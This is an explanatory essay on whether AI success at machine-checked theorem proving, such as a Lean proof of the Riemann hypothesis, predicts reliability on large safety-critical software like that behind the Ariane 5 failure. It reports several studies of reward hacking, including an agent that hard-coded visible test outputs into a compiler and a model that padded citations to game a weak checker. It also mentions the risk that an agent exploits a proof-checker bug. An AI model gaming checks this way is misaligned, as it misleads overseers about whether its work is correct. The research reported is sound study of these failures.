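# Does AI success on compact, checkable tasks predict reliability in large, correctness-critical systems?

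## Compact checkable tasks and sprawling correctness-critical work

A compact, checkable task has a short, self-contained statement and a result that a trusted procedure can accept or reject, even if producing that result takes a lot of work. The clearest example is proving a theorem in a form that a computer can check. Sprawling, correctness-critical work involves a large system where mistakes have serious consequences and correctness depends on facts that are spread across many places and not all written down. Developing a rocket's flight software is an example.

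AI systems have become very good at proving theorems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. People who follow the field disagree about whether such a success predicts how AI will do on rocket software. Some expect little to carry over. Others think ability is general and will show up everywhere in time, and a third group would rather break large systems into pieces that a machine can check. Days after the announcement, Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, wrote that the proof might be a sign of approaching superintelligence, or that the skill behind it might not reach far beyond mathematics and code, so that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding.

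The question matters in practice because developers now give large software projects to agents, which are AI models that work through many steps with tools such as a terminal, an editor and a test runner. A success and a failure show how compact, checkable tasks differ from sprawling, correctness-critical work.

### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines and one short statement

The Riemann zeta function, written ζ, takes a complex number and returns another. Where it returns zero tells mathematicians a good deal about how often prime numbers occur. The hypothesis places nearly all of those zeros on a single line. For every complex number s:

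if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper in ordinary mathematical prose. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write proofs that a machine then checks step by step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked this way. Hales himself led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres, which was written by hand. Its roughly 500,000 lines took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which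 its AI had produced 13 million lines in 11 days.

Nobody has to trust whoever or whatever wrote those lines, because Lean's small core, the proof kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a small trusted part that checks untrusted proofs. The Riemann proof was an unusually hard test of the design, since experts could not make sense of the outline that Alpöge posted with it. "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization," one of them told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

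In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions for judging how much a Lean check of AI-written code establishes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release.

Only a person can settle whether a formal statement matches the informal one. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. Such vetting can catch subtle problems. Every function in Lean has a value at every point, so Mathlib's ζ has one at s = 1, where the ordinary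 function has none. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that when the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal statement, it lacked the clause s ≠ 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If Mathlib's arbitrary value at s = 1 had been 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. The value is about −0.977, so the omission did no harm.

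The main difficulty in compiling a proof this long is hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claim about the work until the company lent him a bigger machine. Dozens of people reported clean builds of the Riemann proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records all 175,187 files compiling without error on the day of the release.

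A library can contain a theorem with the right name but altered definitions underneath, in which case the code doesn't prove the stated theorem. To rule this out, the community wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matches it exactly. Sutherland's audit also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

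An invalid proof can pass if the checker has a bug, and a soundness bug in Lean's own proof kernel had come to light in July 2026. Some feared that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit such a bug than to prove the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls this fear theoretical so far, since he has not seen an agent try it unless somebody asked it to. To guard against such bugs, the exported proof was also run through several checkers written by other people in other programming languages, and they accepted it, as Lean's kernel did. Two of these checkers, one of them Breitner's, have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. Breitner's checker took a little over three minutes on 64 processor threads, while another independent checker took 28 minutes on 80.

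The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a check to mean what it seems to mean. Here it includes the statement, the Mathlib definitions under it, the checkers, and the compilers and hardware that run them. Compactness depends on the statement and the trusted base, and has little to do with the length of the work. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a rewritten version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that its theorem statements are identical to the old ones and that it passed the same kind of checks. The part that a person has to read stayed at about twenty lines.

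Those twenty lines are short partly because other people had already written the definitions. To check the file that contains only the theorem statements, with the proofs left blank, Breitner's checker had to accept 51,692 declarations. The two releases also build on different versions of Mathlib, so the same words could in principle mean slightly different things. Sutherland compared the versions and found that the top-level definitions were the same but some lower-level ones differed. Artificial Wasteland quotes him acknowledging that nobody had formally checked whether the two were equivalent.

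Other theorems have no short statement. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. A machine can check this proof as readily as any other, but the task is much less compact.

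### Ariane 5: an assumption with no single home

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European launcher, veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. No AI was involved, but the case is useful because the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a single number and examined how so many competent people had missed it.

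The launcher carried two inertial reference units, one active and one backup, to measure its attitude and motion. Both ran the same software, taken almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One part of that software aligns the unit before launch. It serves no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. During that time it calculated the "horizontal bias", a quantity related to horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

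Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, which produced a number too large for the space the software allotted it. The backup unit hit the error and shut down, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air forces tore the launcher apart.

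The software relied on the horizontal bias staying small for as long as the alignment function ran. This is a scattered assumption, one that part of a system relies on but that is stated, or left unstated, somewhere else. Readers can follow it from place to place in the Board's account.

Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might overflow, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload ceiling of 80% and because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was sound for the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but the source code contained no reference to it. Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, yet the Board found that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

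The reason the alignment function ran during flight was in a different document, more than ten years old. On early Ariane models, the function allowed a quick restart if the countdown was halted in its last seconds, and a launch team had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The project kept the function for commonality, and the Board presumed this was because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

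The supplier followed the specification for the reference units, the precise statement of what they must do. The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of that specification. It also required a unit to shut its processor down on any error, which is sensible when a random hardware fault strikes one unit and the other is healthy, but bad when both units share a design error.

Several groups each had part of what was needed to see the problem. The supplier had the real unit and tested it rigorously, but never against the Ariane 5 flight sequence. Engineers at the project's simulation facility ran the Ariane 5 trajectory many times, but with software simulating the units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, for reasons the Inquiry Board considered technically valid, including that the units were already considered fully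 qualified. The reviewers could have compared the unit's limits with the trajectory if anyone had declared those limits, and the Board wrote that such a declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Board judged that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed it before launch. Its recommendations therefore addressed information as much as code. They included putting trajectory data in the specifications, identifying every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies, and giving justification documents the same attention as the software. ESA's response, *Ariane 501* (1996), promised systematic reporting by equipment teams on how their units behave and fail, and by system teams on how they will use those units.

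The problem was harder to catch than it looks in hindsight. The same reviews had caught thousands of others, and the Board conceded that errors of this type are hard to detect. Ariane 5 is also well known because it failed, so it shows how a scattered assumption can get past careful people, but not how often that happens.

Formal verification means proving, with machine checking, that a program meets its specification. A proof that the conversion never overflows must assume an upper bound on the horizontal bias. The proof would have succeeded with a bound taken from Ariane 4 flights, and the rocket would still have been lost. A bound taken from the Ariane 5 trajectory would have made the proof fail, and somebody would have found the fault before launch. We can only guess whether verification would have saved the launcher, but attempting the proof would have forced somebody to write the bound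 down.

### Four properties that people run together

The Riemann proof was longer than the Ariane software, although it may seem the smaller task. The proof had 17 million lines, while the instruction that caused the Ariane failure was a single conversion. "Big", "hard" and "messy" cover at least four different properties: length, the number of scattered assumptions, the availability of a check, and the harm an error can do.

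A task's length alone does little to reduce reliability when a machine checks every step, but when nothing catches mistakes, each additional step is another chance to go wrong.

Scattered assumptions are a problem even in short programs. An engineer in 1995, or an agent today, could have found the unprotected conversion by reading every line of the reference unit's source code, but the code did not contain the trajectory that made the conversion dangerous. More skill at reading code would not have supplied it, though it might have prompted someone to ask for it. For the Riemann proof, the corresponding facts were in one public library, stated using definitions that specialists had already debated.

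Some checks are harder to run than others, and a check can cover less than people suppose. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard noted on Xena that in around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A realistic simulation could check Ariane 5, but it was expensive and could find the fault only if it included both the real unit and the right trajectory.

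Developers use automatic checkers to train models as well as to decide whether to accept their work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward a model for answers that a checker accepts. Theorem proving suits this method because the proof kernel can grade any number of attempts without a human. No comparable program can determine whether a launcher's guidance system is safe. If developers use a weaker check instead, such as a set of tests, a model may learn to pass it without doing what the check was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

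The harm an error does depends partly on when the check happens. A failed proof attempt wastes some computing time, since the proof kernel rejects it before anyone relies on it. Even a published mistake is usually recoverable. A sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers, none of which had Lean code. On Ariane 5, the first realistic test of the guidance unit was the flight. If the same overflow had happened on a test bench, fixing it would have taken a few lines of code.

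These properties can vary separately, so an argument about whether success carries over needs to name the property it depends on. An AI system that copes well with length may still be poor at finding unwritten assumptions. A large system with a good check for each part may resemble the Riemann proof more than Ariane.

### Three things that "predict" can mean

The word "predict" hides a similar ambiguity.

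Prediction can mean predicting which model will do better. Suppose model A proves 80% of a set of theorems and model B proves 60%, while on large software projects A succeeds 12% of the time and B 8%. The theorem scores correctly predicted how the models would rank on the software projects, which is useful to a company choosing between them.

The same scores would badly mislead a company that wanted to know what success rate to expect, because the 12% cannot be inferred from the 80%. Estimating that rate requires a sample of the real work with properly graded outcomes. A single famous success is especially weak evidence of a success rate. Torres describes months of repeated, expert-guided work by Alpöge with Claude. The finished proof shows that the mathematician and model together can produce such a result, but not how many attempts failed along the way or how often the two would succeed.

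For safety-critical systems, the usual concern is how often rare, serious failures will occur, and ordinary test scores are of limited use for estimating this. A system that fails once in a thousand uses has about a 90% chance of completing a hundred trials without a failure (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A system that fails once in a million has about a 99.99% chance. A clean record over a hundred trials therefore barely distinguishes the two, although one fails a thousand times as often as the other.

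More trials help predict reliability only if the conditions stay the same. The reference unit had never failed in this way on Ariane 4 because, as the Inquiry Board explained, the horizontal bias could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight. Another hundred Ariane 4 launches would have lengthened the unit's good record without exposing the fault.

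## The view that success in mathematics says little about large systems

In February 2025, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* quoted a joke by the AI researcher Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. AI solved the hypothesis 21 months later. People who hold the view in this section think mathematics came first because it suits the way developers train and check models unusually well. They therefore think success in mathematics is weak evidence of how AI will perform on work without those advantages.

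### Mathematics as the best case

Jay Kruer makes the fullest case for this view in a September 2026 essay, *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*. He wrote it after an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Kruer argues that AI companies can teach a model almost any specific task, as long as somebody can say clearly what better and worse performance look like. But Kruer thinks the resulting skill covers only tasks close to those used in training. If the task changes slightly, the model may fail outright or start reward hacking. In Kruer's view, only a rigorous specification by an expert in the field can prevent reward hacking, and very few people are expert both in a field and in writing specifications. Writing the specification can also cost more than doing the work.

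An agent proving a famous theorem starts with a specification, the theorem's statement, which mathematicians have audited for decades. Mathlib already supplies the definitions, and Lean's designers built it to reject false proofs. Kruer calls these conditions "the absolute best case scenario" for agents, but adds that even Lean has had soundness bugs.

Without a rigorous specification, the best alternative is human review. But people cannot read as fast as models write, and a determined deceiver can get past expert reviewers. Kruer gives the example of xz, a widely used compression tool in which an attacker hid a backdoor. If people have to review everything, models can usefully produce only as much as people have the attention to review.

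Kruer concludes that most firms will go on treating models like a gifted intern, quick and useful under supervision. The essay allows for exceptions, including firms that already pay for rigorous specification and validation, such as chip designers and drug developers, which could let AI work autonomously. Many builders of safety-critical systems might belong in that group. The essay therefore does not rule out AI for correctness-critical work, but it argues that somebody has to specify the work first and that a proved theorem is not evidence that anybody has done so.

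Some of Kruer's evidence is weak. To show that models still need close supervision, Kruer points out that software firms keep hiring engineers who would score far below the models on benchmarks. But firms might also hire them because they want a person to answer for the work, or because they are slow to change.

The point about audited statements is stronger, and it applies even within mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Few of the 372 problems can have been vetted as thoroughly as the Riemann hypothesis.

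Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, was less sure than Kruer. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he wrote that the system behind those results might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might only exploit Lean and synthetic data. He could not tell which, because OpenAI had disclosed too little.

### Walking and hammering

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, reaches a similar conclusion from robotics. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), he starts with the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a simulated world and the real one. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because the hammer moves in the robot's hand, whereas the floor stays still. If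 the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that fails with a real hammer.

Lee compares Go, mathematics and programming to walking because they can all be simulated well. The rules of Go are the same in a model's practice games as in a match against a person. Lean checks a proof the same way during training and afterwards, and a programming language has precise rules for what each program does. Most office work involves other people and the wider world, which nobody knows how to simulate well, so Lee expects slower progress there.

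Lee therefore counts programming as easy to simulate, while Kruer uses software firms as evidence that models need supervision. The Ariane 5 failure suggests how they could both be right. A programming language's rules determine what happens when a program converts a number too large for 16 bits, and a model can practise such conversions as often as its developers like, but the rules don't determine how fast the rocket will fly. *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, also uses rocket design as an example. It says "unknown unknowns" get in the way of simulating rocket design, even though the problem looks like one a computer could simulate in principle.

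A toy experiment shows that a model can do very well on what its training covered and fail just outside it. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (2026), Aatish Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards. But it failed on a board one move from solved, and assigned more than 97% probability to its wrong moves. Random scrambling produces a board within 20 moves of the solution about once in three million tries, so the model had seen almost no such boards in training.

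Bhatia's model was trained only by imitation and only on this puzzle, so its results don't show how often a frontier model fails in this way. But the 99.9% score didn't reveal the problem, because the test boards were generated by the same random scrambling as the training boards.

### When the check is a weak stand-in

Outside mathematics, the checker in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually only approximates the real goal, and nobody can measure by how much.

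In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain the decisions of small programs by citing the facts responsible. Each program allows or blocks an action based on ten facts, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a computer can work out exactly which ones decided each case. The researchers rewarded the model using deliberately weakened checks and tracked its true score with an exact check.

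One weakened check tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. A model can pass this check by citing nearly everything, and the model trained with it learned to do so. By the end of training, its score on the weak check was 0.940, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact check instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

Other imperfect checks did no harm. One could not distinguish between certain related facts, and another used a language model as the judge, but both still tended to rank better explanations above worse ones. This qualifies Kruer's claim that only rigorous specification is good enough. A model can learn the right thing from a check that is wrong in places, as long as the model can't raise its score by getting worse. The experiment covered one narrow kind of task. The size of the damage varied between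 replications, but padding the citations lowered the true score in all ten.

Large programs give a model more room to pass a check without meeting the goal. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programs to write, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests used the same features in combination, as the written specification required. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though.

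One agent, asked to write a C compiler, stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, which is too broad, because they found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined. Showing agents some of the tests that combine features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. Better tests help an agent only if it is already able to fix the failures they reveal. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap.

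The same researchers tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs and handled over 97% of the valid programs in the hidden combination tests. But it also accepted programs that a C compiler must reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The standard suite contained only correct programs, so no failing test alerted the model or its supervisors to this flaw.

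### When the missing fact is somewhere else

A better check can only test for what its author knows. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when their instructions leave something out. It includes several versions of each of 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions. One version gives full instructions, while others leave the goal, the context or the constraints (such as a ban on reading a protected file) vague or missing.

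With full instructions, agents finished the task and followed the constraints in 76.5% of runs. When the researchers left the constraints out of the instructions, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs but followed the constraints in only 4.7%, and they never did both in the same run.

The agents did less badly than the zero suggests. The researchers held them to rules that nobody had told them and gave them tools that made those rules easy to break. A person in the same position might have done little better without asking. But the agents rarely asked about constraints, and someone who saw only the finished work would have thought nothing was wrong.

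Of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth when results were averaged over the incomplete versions. So among the five, success on fully specified tasks did not even predict which models would do better when information was missing. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with information removed, describes a related failure in which agents without the context made systematically wrong assumptions and carried on.

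### When nobody owns the whole

Large projects divide the work, and a fact that matters to the whole system may fall outside everyone's part. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less safely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

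In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

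The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model, and did this for five Claude models. In the team, a manager split the job into eight modules and gave each to a coder, and the coders could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two.

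Reading the transcripts with the help of another model, Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. They were also less likely to notice the missed patients, or to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The researchers then tried several ways of reorganising the team:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team (percentage points) | Share of the gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
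|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work. The document seems to have made the agents' separate decisions more cautious, though it did not lead them to test more. Only the safety lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level. Having coders review one another's work did not, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

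The explanation fits some tasks better than others. When the same researchers had agents build a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. On that task, testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, which was not statistically significant. Even the 84% for sepsis is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed how the agents behaved. The sepsis program was also small enough for one agent to write alone, while a safety lead on a project the size of Ariane 5 would have to understand far more than eight modules.

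### Which obstacles would better training remove?

If Kruer is right that today's models generalise narrowly, the cause is how they learn, and new training methods could change that. Developers can also improve weak checks, for instance by adding invalid programs to a compiler's tests.

Missing facts are a problem with the task, whoever does it. Human engineers failed when the Ariane 5 specification left out the rocket's trajectory, so that omission doesn't show that AI would do worse than people. Training might still teach a model to notice that something is missing and ask. The harness, the software that runs the model and manages its tools, might also help. When Huang and colleagues tested the same five models on incomplete tasks, agents asked for information in 26.6% of runs under one harness and in about 10% under the other three.

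Any large project also has to divide its work, but the sepsis experiment suggests that clear authority can undo some of the harm without retraining.

The view has a mixed record as a way of forecasting. Morris was right that AI might succeed early in mathematics. But a few years ago, Kruer's reasoning would have led people to expect poor results in ordinary programming, where rigorous specifications are rare and tests are incomplete. Lee writes that coding agents have instead revolutionised programming in the last 18 months. Defenders of the view can answer that incomplete tests turned out to be good enough. That may be true, but if people decide whether a check was good enough only after seeing the results, they can't use the view to predict which work AI will do well.

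Computer security is another awkward case for this view. Kruer lists AI-found attacks on FreeBSD, a large operating system, among the achievements that mislead people about autonomy. Finding a way into such a system often means finding an assumption that one part makes and another part fails to guarantee, so models evidently can find some scattered assumptions in code they can read. They can also check their results easily, because an attack either works or it doesn't. But an attacker needs only one assumption to fail, whereas a system is safe only if all the important ones hold, which no single test can show.

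## The view that ability is general and will carry over

People who expect success to carry over attribute the Riemann proof to a more capable model, and they expect that model to be better at almost everything else, including rocket software. They can accept that mathematics suits AI unusually well. They think the ability appeared there first because mathematics has good checkers, and that it will extend to other work as models improve.

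### Scores that rise together

A model's mathematics scores are a fairly good guide to its scores on other tasks, which they would not be if skill in mathematics were separate from other skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

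Psychologists noticed long ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they named the common factor *g*. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in that literature refers to correlations between abilities, however many there are.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes using principal component analysis to look for a similar factor in AI models. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. The largest weight was 0.30, for a set of difficult science questions. Fixing bugs in real repositories had a weight of 0.23, and the hardest problems in FrontierMath,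 a collection of advanced mathematics, had 0.19.

Only one other component was distinguishable from what random data would produce, and just barely. It had positive weights for agent tasks, such as office work in a simulated company, and negative weights for vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Several Claude models were at one end and GPT-5 was at the other, hence the name "Claudiness".

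That second component is small, but it counts somewhat against this view. Among models with the same overall capability, those that were better at agent tasks tended to be worse at the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and that this did not also produce exceptional mathematical ability. However, the analysis covers models only up to about the generation of GPT-5, and Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the weakness was not permanent.

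Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on everything, so developers who raise it raise every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers train each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, though, a developer would have to train for safety-critical work directly, and would need some way of grading it.

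Comparing models released years apart also inflates the correlations. Some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Children's height and vocabulary are correlated for a similar reason, since both increase with age, but teaching a child new words does not make the child taller. To find out whether improving at mathematics helps with other tasks, researchers have to train a model on mathematics alone.

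### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. Gains consistently transferred more in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained to imitate worked solutions, even though the models differed in size, design and training data.

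In a controlled experiment, the researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to reproduce a larger model's solutions, excluding those with wrong answers. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. Each figure below is an average over four benchmarks.

| Type of task | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
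|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Imitation improved the model's mathematics but cut its score on conversation and instruction-following by more than half. Reinforcement learning raised all three averages. Coding was not part of the training, but reinforcement learning raised the coding score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it to 21.9.

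Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes less of the model. They asked both copies to write a resignation email and counted the words that the original model would have ranked differently. The email from the copy trained by reinforcement learning had 14 such words, compared with 158 from the other copy, which had started writing "Wait" and "Hmm" as if it were solving a problem.

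Some of the gain may be less impressive than it looks. About two-thirds of the improvement in other reasoning came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. A base model has had little practice in answering questions, so the training may partly have taught it to give answers in the expected form.

Even so, the coding result counts against Kruer's claim that training produces only skills close to those practised. It also favours the training method that best suits theorem proving. But all 12 benchmarks consisted of short tasks that the researchers could score for accuracy. None required a model to maintain a large system, so the experiment supports transfer only from one kind of compact task to another.

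### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

Supporters of this view also point out that gaps between people and AI tend to close soon after somebody calls them fundamental. The best recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or goal. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, and 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

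Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol led. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's next model scored 62.7% with a Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter.

The two harnesses differ in what information the model retains. The Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting, and was at least 96.7% with the adapter.

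OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July because it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. The foundation now publishes both scores. A company that wants to know what a model can do in normal use will care more about the adapter score.

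Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. With models already available in July, they scored about 99% on the public games. The low official scores therefore reflected the test conditions as well as the models. But people had supplied the strategy in this harness, whereas the adapter only gave GPT-6 Astra a better memory.

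*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the adapter by December. Cheaper systems were also catching up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open-source model that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard while running offline on one graphics card.

GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The benchmark's designers deliberately made the games unfamiliar, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail as soon as a task differs from their training.

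Discovering a game's hidden rules also partly resembles discovering a scattered assumption. Every move in a game has a visible result, and a wrong guess wastes only a few moves. By contrast, engineers could have tested the Ariane reference unit for months using Ariane 4 trajectories and seen nothing wrong. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed by the result but said nobody knew how robust the ability was. He expected the model to do best where its answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended work.

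### Breaking into a simulated company

Breaking into a company's network is much more like work on a large system than playing a puzzle game is, because the network's security depends on how its many machines, accounts and programs fit together. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how two OpenAI models working without human help broke into the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

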